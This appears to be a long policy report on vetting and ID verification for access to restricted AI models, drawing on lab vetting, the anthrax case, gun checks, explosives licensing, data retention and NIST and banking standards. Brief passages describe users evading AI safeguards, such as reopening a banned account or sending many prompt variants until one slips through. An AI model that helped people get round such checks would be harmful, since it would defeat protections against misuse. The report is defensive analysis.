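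The system's best feature is that it keeps checking people after approving them. Approvals now last three years, down from five in 2009. The FBI is notified automatically when police arrest and fingerprint an approved person, and by 2009 it had begun searching its watchlists for approved people's names about every six months. These checks can catch people who change after approval, but only if the change leads to an arrest or a watchlist entry. AI companies can pay for repeated searches of sanctions lists and news, but they don't get the FBI's arrest notices.

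Some federal laboratories go much further, with psychological tests, polygraphs, credit checks, medical examinations and security clearances. These checks are meant to reduce the insider threat, the risk that someone with authorised access will misuse it. NSABB found little evidence that they identify people who would do so. Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but the board thought identifying malevolent intent was "if not impossible, at least extremely difficult". It considered credit checks essentially meaningless, because a graduate student and a tenured professor naturally have very different finances.

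The board recommended against making these extra checks compulsory nationwide. It worried that talented young researchers would choose fields with fewer rules, and that isolating pathogen researchers from other scientists might increase the insider threat. It preferred to rely on managers who know their staff well and colleagues who report worrying changes.

The evidence for that alternative isn't strong either. NSABB relied on the opinions of the experts and institutions it consulted, and didn't measure whether engaged managers prevent attacks. Insider attacks with pathogens are so rare that almost no study could detect whether any measure reduces them. The board's finding therefore means that deeper vetting is unproven, not that it has been shown to fail.

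Its preferred approach would also be hard for an AI company to apply to individuals. A laboratory manager may notice that a colleague has become withdrawn or angry, but OpenAI has no similar way to observe a bug hunter who works alone at home. OpenAI can only ask organisations to supervise their own staff, as it does in its biology programme.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001 somebody posted envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and several media organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Over seven years, investigators looked into more than 1,000 possible suspects. They traced the spores to a flask that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had created and maintained. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Ivins had acted alone in sending the letters.

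Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The Justice Department's case also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory just before each mailing.

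If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, vetting failed several times. The Army hired him in 1980, about a year after he revealed a dangerous side of himself to a psychiatrist. A court-ordered panel of experts later found that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a "secret" clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if the Army had known about it. He left the history off his medical forms. But he named the psychiatrist on disclosure forms, and the background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, according to CBS News' *Panel*.

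Ivins also took a polygraph in 2002 for the investigation, and the examiner decided he had passed. Years later, investigators learned that he had prescriptions for several psychotropic drugs at the time, and asked two other examiners to review the results. Both found "classic" signs that he had used countermeasures, according to the Department of Justice. By then he was a suspect, so hindsight may have influenced the examiners' judgment.

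Congress introduced the FBI assessments after the attacks. Ivins presumably passed one while the FBI was looking for the person who had sent the letters, since he kept working with dangerous pathogens. His outpatient treatment did not in itself bar him under the new categories, whose mental health criteria cover only formal findings of mental incapacity and commitment to an institution.

He kept his security clearance until 10 July 2008, even after he had become the lead suspect, according to the ABA Journal's *Scientist Kept Security Clearance Even as He Became Lead Suspect*, which cited the Washington Post. On the day he lost it, he took part in a briefing on a new plague vaccine. He made threats in a group therapy session that month. According to Lawfare, the expert panel concluded that only his involuntary commitment for psychiatric treatment had prevented a mass shooting. What he said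 in therapy was better evidence of his intent than any database record.

The panel argued that investigators could have enforced the existing rules by following up a name they already had, not that a better psychological test would have predicted the attacks. Its finding about the clearance therefore conflicts less than it seems to with NSABB's doubt that deeper vetting works. None of the panel's members believed that a bioterrorist profile exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). Many people with a psychiatric history never hurt anyone, and strict rules against them give applicants a reason to hide treatment, as Ivins did. NSABB also reported before the panel did, and nobody had briefed it on what the investigation had found about vetting.

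The same investigation also produced a false alarm about Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory. By August 2002 the FBI's interest in him was widely known. He had had nearly unrestricted access to the strain of anthrax in the letters, knew how someone might spread anthrax by post, and had filled several prescriptions in 2001 for an antibiotic that treats it. But he also had an infection at the time that the antibiotic could treat, and planning such scenarios was common in his field. The FBI eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. In 2008 the government agreed to pay him several million dollars to settle a lawsuit.

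### Gun buyers

The best evidence on name checks comes from gun sales, because enough people buy and misuse guns for researchers to measure an effect. A licensed US dealer must inspect the buyer's government photo ID and submit the buyer's details for a federal background check, which searches for convictions and other disqualifying records. Federal law doesn't require this of most private sellers, although some states do.

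RAND, a research organisation, has reviewed the evidence on gun laws for a decade. Its *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows and Supports Laws* (2023) found moderate evidence, RAND's second-highest rating, that requiring background checks on private sales reduces total homicides. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reported that RAND's 2026 review reached the same conclusion and also found moderate evidence that checks on dealer sales reduce firearm homicides. The 2026 review covered 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition.

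The design of the check matters. Under permit-to-purchase laws, people need a permit from the police or another authority before they can buy a gun, and often have to apply in person and give fingerprints. RAND (2026) became more confident that these laws may reduce homicides, though it still rated the evidence as limited. In a 2020 study of four states, Alexander McCourt and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University estimated that Connecticut's permit law was associated with 28 per cent fewer firearm homicides, and Missouri's repeal of its law with 47 per cent more. They found no consistent benefit in the two states that had extended background checks without permits. The Journalist's Resource's *Can universal background checks curb gun violence?* likewise summarised the research as suggesting that checks can be effective when combined with permits.

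The studies can't fully separate the permits' effect from other changes in those states. But the extra effort, delay and contact with an official may matter as much as the name search. If so, an AI company that wanted the same effect would need more than an automated check that takes a few minutes.

Background checks seem less likely to stop mass shooters. The Violence Project, a US research group, compiled a database of public mass shootings from 1966 to 2019. It could establish how the shooter got the guns in about two-thirds of the cases, and 77 per cent of those shooters had bought at least some of their guns legally.

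Some shooters passed background checks only because the records were incomplete. The man who killed more than two dozen people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017 had been convicted of domestic violence while in the Air Force. The conviction should have barred him from buying guns, but the Air Force had never reported it to the FBI.

Background checks on gun buyers probably work better against ordinary gun homicide than against mass shootings, because many of the people who commit ordinary gun homicide already have criminal records, and some act on impulse. Mass shooters are much rarer, often plan for weeks, and frequently have no record that would bar them. Name checks on AI users may likewise work better against some threats than others. Some cybercriminals offend repeatedly, and prosecutors or sanctions authorities have named a number of them. Someone who wanted to make a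 biological weapon is more likely to resemble a mass shooter, with few or no earlier offences.

### Buyers of explosives ingredients

The European Union vets buyers of chemicals that have ordinary uses but can also go into home-made explosives. Under the current regulation, in effect since February 2021, anyone can buy weak versions of the restricted chemicals. Members of the public need a licence to buy stronger ones, up to a maximum strength, and each member state chooses whether to issue licences. This system resembles trusted access to AI models.

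An authority considering a licence application has to look at why the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker version would do, how they will store it, and whether they have criminal convictions anywhere in the EU. Professional buyers don't need a licence, but sellers have to check their ID, their trade and what they plan to use the chemical for. Sellers also have to report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours.

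It is hard to tell how many attacks this prevents, partly because attacks are rare. An earlier, looser regulation had applied since 2014. In 2017, Britain was still in the EU and had its own licensing scheme. That year, the brothers behind the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people, had relatives and friends order chemicals for them and gave innocent explanations. Background checks on those buyers would not have examined the brothers.

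Reports about purchases can reveal things that a criminal record doesn't. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, bought fertiliser through a farm business he had registered. Months before the attack, Norwegian customs gave his name to the security service because he had bought a small amount of chemicals from a shop in Poland, but the service didn't follow up in time. Norway is not in the EU, and the attack came before either regulation, but a search of criminal records would have been much less useful than that report. An AI company gets similar evidence whenever a user sends a request, though it also has to notice the request and act on it.

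### What a modest filter is worth

A search of sanctions lists and convictions can still keep out people whom the authorities have already identified, if they apply under their own names. It also makes applying harder for those who don't, because they need a borrowed or stolen identity, a recruit with a clean record or a convincing front company. Companies can repeat the search every few months at little cost.

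It also matters less that most flags are wrong if a flag leads only to further questions. A flagged applicant who keeps access to the default model while a reviewer calls her employer loses some time, but nobody has accused her of anything. The 1.6 per cent figure is a good reason not to ban everyone who is flagged, but it doesn't show that the company should stop screening applicants.

Whether the vetting is good enough depends on the size of the harm and the alternative. If each harmful user of the restricted model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million per harmful user. The vetting in the example stops 16 of them, preventing $160 million of expected damage. That is $160,000 for every honest person it wrongly flags, which is probably a good trade.

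This compares vetting with giving the model to everyone who applies, but a company could also give it to nobody. Compared with that, vetting lets in four harmful people, who would cause an expected $40 million of damage, and about 98,980 honest people. Releasing the model to vetted applicants is therefore worthwhile if the honest people gain more than about $400 each. Many people who defend networks for a living would gain more than that.

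If the harm is instead a pandemic that costs $10 trillion, the same vetting and the same one-in-a-thousand chance mean that the four people who get in would cause $40 billion of expected damage. Honest users would have to gain about $400,000 each to offset this. These figures are invented, and the expected damage from granting access would be much lower if the harmful users could get equivalent help from an open-weight model. But they show why a company might reasonably accept a filter for cyber models that it would reject for the most dangerous biological ones.

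A company may also rely too much on vetting. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other security measures, such as regular reinvestigation of employees. If a company uses vetting instead of monitors that block unsafe answers, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the few harmful people who pass can do more damage than they could with an ordinary account.

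## Accountability, deterrence and privacy

If neither an ID nor a records search can show what a person intends, the best argument for asking for ID is that the company may not need to know. With a verified name, it can ban a person instead of an account, recognise when several accounts belong to one user, and tell investigators whom to look for if a crime follows. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the company's goal for trusted access as building "the trust, verification, and accountability" that wider release requires.

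### Banning a person instead of an account

A Canadian case shows why a company might want photo ID. In June 2025 OpenAI's misuse-detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had been describing violent scenarios, and OpenAI banned it. The company did not tell the police because it saw no "credible and imminent" plan to hurt anyone, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. In February 2026, aged 18, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Police said she had also injured about 25, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered that she had a second account only after the police named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

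If OpenAI had checked ID at sign-up, it could have recognised her when she opened a second account. But it would have had to check everybody, because she was using an ordinary chatbot and not a restricted model. Keeping her off ChatGPT would not necessarily have prevented the shooting either. Survivors filed 30 lawsuits in September, in addition to seven that victims' families had filed in April, and argue that OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the first account, according to The New York Times (2026). OpenAI presumably already held some identifying details, since it could match the second account to a published name, but in June 2025 it chose not to pass any on.

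To ban a person, a company also has to keep something from the ID check and compare later applicants with it. A document number is easy to compare, but a banned user can come back with a passport instead of a driver's licence. Comparing names and birth dates would catch that, though two people sometimes share both. Software can also convert a face into a list of numbers, called a template, and use it to look for the same face among new applicants, whatever document they use.

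Searching a list of faces is much more error-prone than comparing one selfie with one card. Paravision's software, among the best in the DHS test, made about three false matches per million comparisons. A company with a list of 100,000 banned faces would compare each new applicant with all of them, and at that rate more than a quarter of honest applicants would match somebody on the list. The company could require a closer match, but it would then miss more banned users who return. Alternatively, it could count a face match only when the name or birth date also matches.

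It isn't clear whether Anthropic does any of this. On its help page, Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who someone is, but further down it adds "our legal and safety obligations", which could cover keeping a banned person out.

### What has to go right

For a name to prevent or punish misuse, four things have to be true:

1. The name is right.
2. The company logs what the account does and reviews the logs.
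3. Somebody acts on what the logs show before the harm is done.
4. The user is within reach of the law and fears being caught.

If each condition held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time. But some of the benefits need fewer of them. Investigators can still use a name and a log after a crime has happened. Deterrence depends on what the user believes, so it can work even if nobody is reading the logs that day.

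A fraudster who uses a model to write scam messages is the easiest case for ID checks. He wants to keep earning, so a ban under his real name would hurt him, and the logs would be evidence against him. His victims' losses also build up gradually, which gives the company time to act. He can buy or rent someone else's identity, but that costs money and leaves a witness. If he lives somewhere whose police won't cooperate with foreign investigators, he has much less to fear.

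State-backed hackers have little fear of prosecution because their own government won't hand them over, and the name on the account is probably someone else's. A company would be more likely to detect their campaigns from the requests they send its model than from an ID check. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported the first large-scale spying campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely, according to Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). The paper adds that suspected Chinese operators reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. The ID record might still help counterintelligence officers, since a person who lent an identity may live in the country whose model the hackers are using.

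The threat of punishment does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter apparently did. Only a timely report or intervention helps in such cases, and the company has to distinguish a real plan from much violent fiction, anger and curiosity. An attacker who hopes to stay unknown, like whoever posted the anthrax letters in 2001, might well avoid a service that stores his questions under his real name. The ID check would then have done some good, though this would not appear in the company's statistics, and he may ask his questions elsewhere.

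### Why fewer refusals come with more logging

Investigators need a name to know who held an account and logs to know what that person did with it. Without the name, the person can also open another account. The companies therefore tend to ask for both when they relax a model's refusals.

Many business customers had arranged for zero data retention, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, including when customers reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

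Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Someone might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Each looks like a single failed request, but together they are obviously an attack. The company said the same of state espionage and of data extortion, in which criminals steal files and threaten to publish them. It also wanted to detect thieves using a customer's login.

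By default no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log that they can't alter records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

OpenAI told customers in April that access to its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on zero data retention. It was especially concerned about customers who came through other companies' platforms, where it could see less about users and their purposes. OpenAI says that approval for its trusted-access programme still doesn't include zero data retention, and that customers with zero data retention must set up a special monitoring system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

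A thirty-day retention period is short for some threats. If someone asked innocent-seeming questions in January about growing a virus and released it in June, Anthropic would still know who had held the account but would have deleted the questions in February. A longer period would help investigators but further reduce every other customer's privacy.

Many businesses found even 30 days of data retention too long. Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let a supplier store their clients' information, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Both companies then designed ways to monitor use without holding readable data themselves.

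OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns across a customer's requests, which stay in storage the customer controls or which OpenAI stores under the customer's encryption keys. If it finds something, the customer gets the full alert. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff see only the type and severity of the risk, which they can use to decide whether to act. An innocent customer can appeal by choosing to show OpenAI the requests.

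Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working with more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and warnings go to the customer's security team. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the system requires no review by Anthropic employees. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the public Fable models with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* does not extend this temporary option to Mythos, and Anthropic can withdraw the option in response to misuse.

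These designs suit an honest bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen key, because the bank knows its staff and wants to catch the culprit. They work less well if the customer itself is the problem, since a shell company that had lied its way through vetting would receive the warnings about its own behaviour. OpenAI's version is somewhat safer in that case because OpenAI learns that something serious has happened and can cut off access, but it would have little evidence to give the police. For the most dangerous models, an AI company should probably insist on holding readable logs, or on choosing who reviews them, even if it loses some customers.

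### Models that ask for no ID

In June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, security experts argued about how far ahead these models were of those an attacker could use anonymously.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The signatories, 126 by the time SC Media reported on it, called Anthropic's Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi 2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could do the work that had alarmed the government. Stamos had also reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models did not also pose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

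Stamos himself made a narrower claim in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He said other models could match Fable 5's analysis of individual flaws, but only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn the results into fully autonomous attacks. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the government's order, complained that some of the letter's signatories were playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, a co-founder of an AI security start-up, said the letter's statements contradicted each other, and pointed out that most defenders couldn't get Mythos anyway.

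Soon afterwards, in July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared open-weight models with older closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, whose weights its developer, Moonshot, planned to publish that month (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI later estimated the gap between closed models and GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In November, the Romanian outlet Mediafax, drawing on WIRED, reported on tests by the evaluation company Vals in two simulated company networks (*Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele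 americane de top*).

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to models released 4 months earlier |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Similar to a model released nearly 7 months earlier |
| AISI and CAISI, 32-step network attack | Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average | Best US models reached step 28.5 |
| AISI and CAISI, 41 flaws in Chrome's software | Kimi K3 gained the power to run any code in none | Best US models did so in 20 on average |
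| Epoch AI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.3 | Similar to the best models 6 to 7 months earlier |
| Vals, two simulated networks | DeepSeek met 73% of goals | GPT-6 Sol, with restricted access, met about 81% |

The signatories seem to have been right that other American models could do much of what Fable 5 did, and that open-weight models were only months behind. But Kimi K3's results in July support Stamos's own distinction, because the best closed models were far better at building a complete attack. Kimi K3 was still dangerous, since it finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop the attempts.

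The Vals result is the most relevant to photo ID. Individuals who pass OpenAI's identity and security checks get a version of GPT-6 Sol that refuses less. They don't get fewer refusals on the stronger Astra models, which OpenAI reserves for organisations that pass a further review. So the check on individuals protects the model that already has a fairly good substitute. An attacker who switched from GPT-6 Sol to DeepSeek would have met about a tenth fewer goals across the Vals tests, and about a fifth fewer in the harder network, where GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek met 21. Each attempt would have cost two or three dollars instead of 17 to 46.

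The restricted models have meanwhile improved again. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards turned off for the test, had solved its hardest simulated network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Verifying organisations therefore protects a larger advantage than checking individuals does, at least until open-weight models catch up.

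A lead of a few months can still be useful in cybersecurity, because defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools. According to a research summary reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American companies with access to Mythos Preview disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than a comparison group of Chinese technology firms, and about 40 per cent more than 26 large companies outside China. These figures are only a rough guide to the benefit, because Anthropic chose the 13 companies and some of the difference may reflect which ones it chose.

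Lawfare interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as an admission that governments could no longer confine AI's offensive cyber abilities to harmless users. That seems right for the abilities open-weight models already have, but it doesn't follow that companies should drop photo ID checks for newer ones.

When someone misuses Claude or ChatGPT, the company can read, link and report their requests. The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it on their own computers, and can't ban them. Requiring ID for fairly ordinary security questions might therefore push some attackers to open-weight models, where nobody could see their requests.

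None of these figures measures how far behind open-weight models are in biology, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted that people can remove the safeguards on biological abilities too, but gave no measurement. A few months' lead also helps defenders less in biology, where they have no quick patch, than in cybersecurity. But until an open-weight model can help make a pathogen, checks on access to restricted models prevent more misuse, because attackers have no equally good alternative.

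### What lawful users pay

Everyone who passes a check hands over a copy of a document and often a record of their face. Under its privacy policy of 8 July 2026, Anthropic may collect an image of the ID, details on it such as the ID number and birth date, a photo or video of the user, templates of their facial geometry, and the result of the check, according to NDTV. The policy applies to Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans. Business customers and developers on commercial terms have separate agreements.

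Anthropic stated a broad purpose in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, saying it might ask people to confirm their age or identity to keep its services "safe and secure". Its spokespeople described the appeal for flagged accounts, and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said the change was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". So the change did not add an ID requirement for access to dangerous capabilities, though a user asked for a passport in the weeks after the Commerce order could easily have thought it did.

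An ID check makes sense as a form of appeal when the suspicion is about who the user is. Someone whose account looked like one of thousands run by a reseller can show that she is a real person. If Anthropic had flagged her for asking how to break into a hospital's network, a passport would not resolve the suspicion. Restoring her account under a verified name would only make it easier to hold her accountable for any later misuse.

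Critics worried about the concentration of data. Vineet Kumar, founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, told NDTV that collecting IDs and biometrics raised questions about whether it was necessary and proportionate, and how the data would be stored. SC Media noted that users had criticised Persona's data retention and its links to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Anthropic says on its help page that it collects only the minimum data it needs, does not train models on it and does not share it for marketing.

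Anthropic also says that Persona, not Anthropic, holds the ID and the selfie. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system when needed, such as to review an appeal, and either company may have to answer a valid legal demand. An earlier version of the page let Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention. The current version limits the contractors to providing and supporting "verification and fraud prevention", which is not obviously narrower.

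Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the data, but its help page doesn't give the period. In a forum thread, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a user who criticised OpenAI's check on developers' organisations quoted Persona's policy on face scans. Under that policy, Persona would destroy the scans when verification was complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on the client's instructions. The user inferred that Persona kept ID images indefinitely, but the quoted passage doesn't establish this. European privacy law requires consent to be freely given. Another user, who wasn't a lawyer, argued that consent to a face scan doesn't meet this requirement if refusing means losing access to the model. The objection also applies to flagged Claude users, who lose their means of regaining access if they decline to verify.

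Large customers had more success protecting their privacy. Banks and other companies got Anthropic to change its 30-day rule within three months. The individuals who have to show their faces have no comparable bargaining power.

Photo ID checks can threaten some people's safety as well as their privacy. Security researchers often work under pseudonyms, sometimes because the criminals or governments they study would retaliate. An exile who analyses the spyware her home government uses against dissidents has good reason both to want a capable model and to avoid putting her passport on file. If she uses an open-weight model instead, the check has driven away the kind of defender it was supposed to help.

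Companies have lost control of ID images. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said attackers had breached a customer-support contractor and might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which users had sent to appeal decisions about their age. Three months earlier, Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date, exposed about 13,000 selfies and ID photos that users had submitted for verification. Its privacy policy had said it would delete such images immediately after the check. The Persona files that researchers found in February 2026 seem to have been software, not users' documents.

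The Discord breach resembles Anthropic's situation in that appeals give staff or contractors a reason to open the images. Leaving the images in Persona's system keeps them out of a help desk's files, as long as users don't attach their passports to support emails. But Persona serves many companies, so a breach there could be much larger. It would also help impostors pass other companies' checks, since each stolen record could contain a real document and a matching face, and the victim can replace only the document.

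A company can reduce this risk by deleting the images once it has made a decision and any appeal is over. It could keep only a scrambled code, computed from the document number with a secret key, and check new applicants' documents against it. The company would then recognise a banned user who returned with the same passport, even though it had deleted the image. But it would miss one who returned with a different document, and it would have no image to give the police if they asked for one.

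## What regulators accept as sufficient verification

An AI company that asks for photo ID mostly decides for itself how much proof is enough. Governments have detailed standards for verifying identity, and banks have followed identity rules for more than twenty years, but regulators wrote both for other services. Newer AI rules address dangerous capabilities directly but leave user checks almost entirely to the companies.

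### NIST's three levels

The most detailed official standard is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), part of the SP 800-63-4 series. US federal agencies follow the series for their online services, and other organisations can adopt it voluntarily. NIST grades identity proofing at three identity assurance levels, IAL1 to IAL3, and grades logins on a separate scale.

NIST also grades an applicant's identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. Student cards, employee badges and phone or bank accounts are fair evidence, and an ordinary driver's licence is strong. Superior evidence carries its issuer's digital signature, as a passport chip or a mobile driver's licence does.

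At every level in NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements*, an organisation must collect evidence, check that it is genuine, confirm the applicant's details, and confirm that the evidence belongs to the applicant.

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One piece | One superior piece, two strong pieces, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Is it genuine? | Automated scan, human inspection or signature check | Same, but evidence counts as superior only after a signature check | Same as IAL2 |
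| Are the details right? | Comparison with an authoritative or credible source | Comparison with such a source, or the issuer's signature | Same as IAL2 |
| Is it the applicant's? | One proof, such as a face match or a code sent to a validated address | Proof for every piece, if the check is remote | Face or other biometric comparison |
| Supervision | None needed | None needed | An agent in the room, or on video at a kiosk the organisation controls |

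At every level, the organisation must also send a notice to an address it has validated for the applicant. If the applicant is using a stolen identity, its real owner may find out from this notice.

### Where a photographed ID and a selfie fall

An applicant who photographs a driver's licence and takes a selfie has supplied enough evidence for IAL1, because the licence counts as one piece of strong evidence and the face comparison is optional. But the company must also compare the applicant's details, including a government number, with an authoritative or credible source. A vendor that only examines the picture skips this step, so its check doesn't reach even IAL1, however good its software is.

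The same applicant needs one more document for IAL2. A photograph of a passport isn't enough on its own, because NIST lets an organisation count the passport as strong evidence at most unless the organisation checks the signature on the chip.

An AI company could reach IAL2 without meeting applicants in person. It could ask them to scan their passport's chip with a phone, then compare a selfie with the signed portrait stored on it. An applicant with only a driver's licence could add a phone account as fair evidence. The company would confirm with a reliable source that the phone number belongs to the person named on the licence and send a code to that number. It would still have to check the applicant's other details.

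These additions would make things harder for a thief, who would need the victim's phone as well as their card. They would do little against people who lend their identities, because a lender can read out a code as easily as take a selfie.

IAL3 would make lending an identity more inconvenient. The applicant must appear in person or use a supervised kiosk, where a trained agent looks for signs of coercion and for putty or glue on the part of the body being scanned. The organisation keeps a biometric sample and normally issues the login device during an attended session. A copier with 24,000 accounts would have to send 24,000 people to appointments. But two of the Americans who lent their identities to overseas IT workers went to drug tests in person, so an appointment would not stop everyone.

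IAL3 would also exclude many honest users, because few companies could run offices or kiosks in every country they serve. It would still establish only a user's identity.

NIST is more flexible than the AI companies about how applicants prove that evidence is theirs. IAL2 has a pathway without automated face comparison, in which a member of staff can compare the faces or the organisation can post a code to an address it has confirmed with an authoritative source. NIST recommends offering more than one pathway. This would help some blind applicants who struggle with selfies, though they would still have to capture images of their documents.

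Sending a code by mail also slows down anyone opening accounts in bulk, which NIST considers a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks. NIST warns that relatives can intercept the letter and that fraudsters can have mail forwarded.

### The European levels

The European Union's eIDAS regulation sets low, substantial and high assurance levels for electronic identification across member states. At the low level, the provider can assume that an applicant's evidence is genuine. At the substantial level, it must check the evidence and reduce the risk that the document is lost, stolen or expired. At the high level, it must also compare the applicant's face or another physical characteristic with an authoritative source.

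The eIDAS levels grade a whole identity scheme, including its logins, so they don't match NIST's levels exactly. They apply to schemes that EU member states put forward for recognition, so a private company's photo ID check has no eIDAS level of its own. A selfie check resembles one part of the high level, but a company that doesn't check whether a passport has been reported stolen may not meet the substantial level.

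EU countries are due to offer people a digital identity wallet at the high assurance level by the end of 2026. An AI company could then ask a European applicant for a signed credential instead of a photograph.

### What a bank does after checking ID

US banks have had to run customer identification programmes since 2003. A bank collects a new customer's name, birth date, address and an identification number, which for an American is usually a Social Security number. It then verifies the customer's identity using documents, other sources such as a credit bureau, or both. The bank must be able to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity.

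The rule sets no maximum error rate, so two banks whose software performs very differently could both comply. A bank can generally rely on government ID, but it has to take any signs of fraud into account. It also needs procedures for customers it can't verify, including when to refuse or close an account.

The bank's other duties continue after the account opens. It has to understand the customer relationship, build a risk profile, watch for suspicious transactions and keep its information up to date, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN’s Proposed CDD Rule*. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, oversees these duties. In *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (April 2026), it proposed to "fundamentally reform" the programmes banks use to carry them out.

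Suppose a florist opens an account and expects to deposit about $8,000 a month. Her passport is genuine and the selfie matches. In the third month, $400,000 arrives from a foreign company and leaves again the next day. The ID check identified her correctly, but the payments don't fit her risk profile, which is based on what the bank knows about her business. The bank should investigate, and may have to report the transactions to FinCEN.

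When a company opens an account, the bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company and one person who controls it. The bank checks who these people are, but it can rely on what the customer declares about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the declaration. A shell company could therefore put forward a real person with a valid passport who owns the company only on paper. Trusted access programmes have the same weakness.

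Banking regulation treats ID as a first step. OpenAI similarly checks whether a customer uses GPT-Rosalind for the purpose it approved. But money launderers usually have to move money repeatedly, which gives a bank several chances to notice and sometimes to freeze the remaining money. An AI company can't take back an answer, so if it copied the banks, it would have to do more of its monitoring before the model answers.

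### Signed licences at the bank

In FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials* of 8 September 2026, FinCEN and the staffs of the banking agencies explained how banks could treat digital IDs. They use "verifiable digital credential" to mean a signed record tied to a device, such as a mobile driver's licence.

A bank may use an unexpired, government-issued credential to verify a customer, in person or online. The credential must show nationality or residence and include a photograph or similar safeguard. Mobile driver's licences normally meet these requirements. The bank needs the technology to extract the credential's information, and its identification programme must allow the method. The agencies neither required nor prohibited digital credentials, and said their answers did not change any legal obligation.

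The agencies let a bank use a private company's credential as supporting evidence, but the bank has to ensure that the issuer authenticates people as strictly as the bank itself would. An AI company would be wise to make the same check before accepting another company's "verified" badge.

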